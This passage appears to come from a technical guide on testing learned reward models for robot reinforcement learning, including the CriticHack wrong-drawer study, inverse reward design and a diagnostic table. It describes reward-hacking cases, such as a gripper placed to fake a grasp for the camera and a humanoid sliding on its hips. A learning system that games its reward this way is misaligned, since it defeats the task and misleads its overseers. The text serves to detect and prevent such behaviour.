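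Testers often try too few failed attempts to notice false positives. If n failed attempts produce none, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty failed attempts without a false positive still allow a rate of about 10%. A detector with that rate would pass this test 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). With a 10% rate, only 16% of the rewarded attempts in the example would be real successes. For 90% of them to be real, the rate has to be about 0.2%, and showing that takes about 1,400 failed attempts without a false positive.

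The rule applies to separate attempts of the kind the robot will make in training. Thirty frames from one failed attempt count as one attempt, and testing the detector on more dropped blocks will not show how it handles a hidden block.

### Sorting failures by kind

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a good average can hide the one failure that matters. A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward comes from Robometer (*Robometer*, 2026), a model that was trained on about a million recordings and scores videos of robots against a written instruction. Before fine-tuning, the arm succeeded in 17% of attempts, opened the upper drawer instead in 14%, and failed in other ways in the remaining 69%.

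Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure is high because the other failures make up 83% of all failures, and Robometer scored successes above those about 91% of the time.

Luo and colleagues then trained the arm on this reward. Over five runs, success rose by 10 percentage points and wrong-drawer attempts by 11. When they trained on the simulator's exact record of the middle drawer instead, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer attempts hardly changed. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same flaw as Robometer.

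The explanation comes from a simplified picture of training, in which the algorithm raises the reward while keeping the new policy close to the old one. The best policy then makes each attempt τ more or less likely according to its reward:

p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

A large β keeps the policy close to where it started. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts together, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. As an illustration, if every attempt earns the average for its kind and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer attempts rise from 14% to 23%. Wrong-drawer attempts become more common even though successes score highest, because both replace other failures that score much lower.

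A tester can check the reward without a training run by comparing the average reward for each kind of failure with the average for the attempts that this failure could replace. If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common.

On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer attempt could replace any other attempt, so its reward is compared with the average over all attempts. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube that sat next to a decoy cube. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the right cube, and the reward for wrong stacks is compared with the reward for successes. In one layout, wrong stacks earned an average reward of 0.67 and right ones 0.55, and training raised wrong stacks from 20% of attempts to 69%. With the two cubes swapped, training on the same reward eliminated wrong stacks. A reward that passes the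 check in one layout can therefore fail it in another.

The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Luo and colleagues tried it in nine studies, and its prediction was right in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. This is a good record, but it covers only two tasks, and all the training was in simulation. The check also works only on kinds of failure that the tester has thought of beforehand.

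Changing the instruction is another useful way to test a reward model that takes instructions as input. Luo and colleagues changed an instruction to name the upper drawer instead of the middle one, but Robometer still gave higher scores to recordings in which the arm had opened the middle drawer. Its scores reflected whether a drawer was opened, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

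### While the robot learns

The classic warning sign that a reward doesn't measure the task is that it keeps rising while independently judged success does not. Spotting this requires someone to judge attempts during training, for example 20 random ones every few hours. A random sample can miss a new trick that earns reward without doing the task. If 5% of attempts use the trick, 20 random attempts will include none of them 36% of the time. The judge should also watch the 20 attempts with the highest reward, where a trick that earns a lot of reward will soon be common.

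This warning sign never appeared on the drawer task, because success rose along with the reward. The judge has to count kinds of failure as well as successes, and should also recheck some of the successes. Luo and colleagues separately counted every attempt in which the arm opened the upper drawer, whether or not it also opened the correct one. The share of these attempts rose by 16 percentage points with Robometer and by 5 with the exact record.

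Wrong-drawer attempts increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so training more gently or stopping early reduces them but does not eliminate them.

Human judgements can also correct the reward during training. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) argues that a success classifier can prevent exploitation from the start only if its negative examples cover everything the robot could do. In its method, a person instead labels a modest number of situations as they come up. *SERL* (2024), a software package for learning on real robots, includes an automatic version that adds the robot's own states to the classifier's examples of failure. Neither method replaces a human judge, because a robot can exploit the reward even when a program keeps relearning it, as Ibarz and colleagues warn.

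### After training

The final score should come from something the reward did not use, as when people counted goals for the soccer robot. For a drawer, a ruler is enough. Luo and colleagues ran their policies on a real Franka arm without further learning, 120 trials for each row:

| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
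| Simulator's exact record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

If only successes were reported, the Robometer policies would look like an improvement, and with this many trials their success rate can't be distinguished from that of the policies trained on the exact record. The difference in the last column is 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

The last row shows the results of Luo and colleagues' fix, which corrects the images before Robometer scores them. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position and renders the images again. Opening the wrong drawer then receives little reward, because the new images show that drawer as it was before the attempt. In the stacking layout where wrong stacks had reached 69%, the fix reduced them to zero and raised success from 19%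 to 82%.

Nobody can rewind a real table this way, so the fix works only for training in simulation. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

Testing the old policy one week and the new one the next can give a wrong answer, because robots wear out. Ibarz and colleagues found that worn gripper fingers reduced one policy's performance by 5% after as few as 800 grasps. The tester should alternate between the policies on the same day, as Luo and colleagues did.

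### Documented cases

Researchers mostly share stories of reward exploitation by word of mouth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts from across machine learning, only some of which involve robots.

In the best-known case, described in 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp objects, using a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The people saw the scene from a single viewpoint, and the robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers say, in an account quoted by Dharna and colleagues, that they fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, without changing the learning method. On a real robot, a second camera at the side would also make depth easier to judge. The arm that waved its gripper in front of Hertweck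 and colleagues' camera is a similar case, but the remedy there was a change to the reward formula.

Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with an algorithm that rewards new ways of moving, and sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that a value near zero was impossible. Then they removed the usual rule that ends an attempt when the torso drops too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with both feet in the air almost the whole time. Restoring the height rule would prevent this, but without it, a reward that counts "no foot on the ground" as a jump would also reward the humanoid for sliding on its hips.

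*Robometer* reports that when a physical arm was learning with the earlier RoboReward model, the model gave high scores for handling the wrong object, and these false positives reinforced the behaviour. The remedy was a new reward model, also called Robometer, trained partly on failed attempts and on recordings paired with the wrong task. Luo and colleagues then found the same weakness in Robometer. The camera images were accurate and the robot did not interfere with the camera, but the reward model scored the images incorrectly.

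### Goals that a robot can confirm only by perception

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) noted that most research on reinforcement learning assumes the learner receives its reward directly, even if it sees only part of the rest of the world. A robot that has to clean an office can confirm that the office is clean only through its own imperfect perception. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, and if it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more. The paper also describes a designer who notices that a good cleaning robot uses a lot of bleach and so rewards the robot for using bleach, which it could do by pouring the bleach away.

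Everitt and colleagues later worked out when a learner can and cannot overcome such false readings. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) added an exact test for whether a stand-in reward is hackable. In its example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean. The stand-in is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, and the stand-in counts clean rooms. It ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (two rooms, worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen (one room, worth 3), so it is hackable. If the kitchen were worth 2, counting rooms would never reverse the true order. Step 4 of the procedure checks for such reversals.

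Finding no way to hack a reward is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper also proves that if a robot could follow any policy, including random mixtures, any two rewards that rank policies differently would be hackable unless one were constant. A tester can therefore approve a reward only for behaviour the robot is likely to reach.

### Inverse reward design

The methods so far are ways to find errors in the reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that some errors will remain. Their robot therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as the definition of it.

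The assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the weights that express what the designer wants, and φ̃ the average feature totals (such as metres of grass crossed) when a robot follows w̃ in those environments. Then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

where β is how reliable the designer is. From this, the program works backwards to a probability for every possible w*.

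Suppose the designer tested the robot only on grass and dirt, and it now comes to lava. The lava total in φ̃ is zero, so the written reward gives no evidence about lava's weight. The program might assign equal probability to −10, 0 and +10. If each step costs 1, a six-step route across one lava cell scores −16, −6 or +4, and a ten-step detour scores −10 in every case. The shortcut averages −6, so a robot that maximised the average would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, and it takes the detour.

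The test used a simulated grid world whose training maps had no lava and whose test maps were 5% lava. The measure was how often the robot entered a lava cell. In one version, the robot had two terrain sensors whose readings always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava, but the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

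In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw numbers for each cell. Planning for the worst case still kept the robot away from lava when the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. This planning worked less well when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, which is the setup most like a robot with a trained success detector. The classifier could label lava as a target before the program accounted for any uncertainty.

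The method has to solve planning problems just to interpret the reward, which is slow even on a grid. It also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The test used simulated designers who made simple random errors, while real designers make systematic ones. The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, so it would walk around a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will work better than always avoiding the unknown.

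A robot that learns on hardware can use the idea without the mathematics. Its program stores the range of readings from the approved tests. When a reading falls outside that range, or when two sensors that used to agree no longer do, the program withholds the reward and asks a person.

### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Measured reward rises, judged success does not | The robot is exploiting the reward | Watch the attempts with the highest reward |
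| Success rises, and so does one kind of failure | That failure scores above the attempts it replaces | Compare average rewards by kind of failure |
| Reward rises when somebody covers a sensor | The program treats a missing reading as a good one | Delete that reading from a recorded failure and recompute the reward |
| The detector did well on recordings, but most early rewards are false | Real successes are rare | Count false positives in several hundred new failures |
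| Success rises, measured reward stays flat | The detector misses successes, or a threshold is too strict | Compute the reward on attempts that a person judged successful |
| Reward changes overnight or after a repair | Different light, a moved camera or a shifted encoder zero | Repeat one staged success and one staged failure |
| The robot stands still | Penalties outweigh progress, or noise counts as progress | Record the reward of a motionless robot |
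| Reward stays high in a new room, success drops | The detector relies on the background or on positions | Repeat the near misses in that room |
| A finished policy gets worse without further training | Worn hardware | Alternate it with an older policy on the same day |
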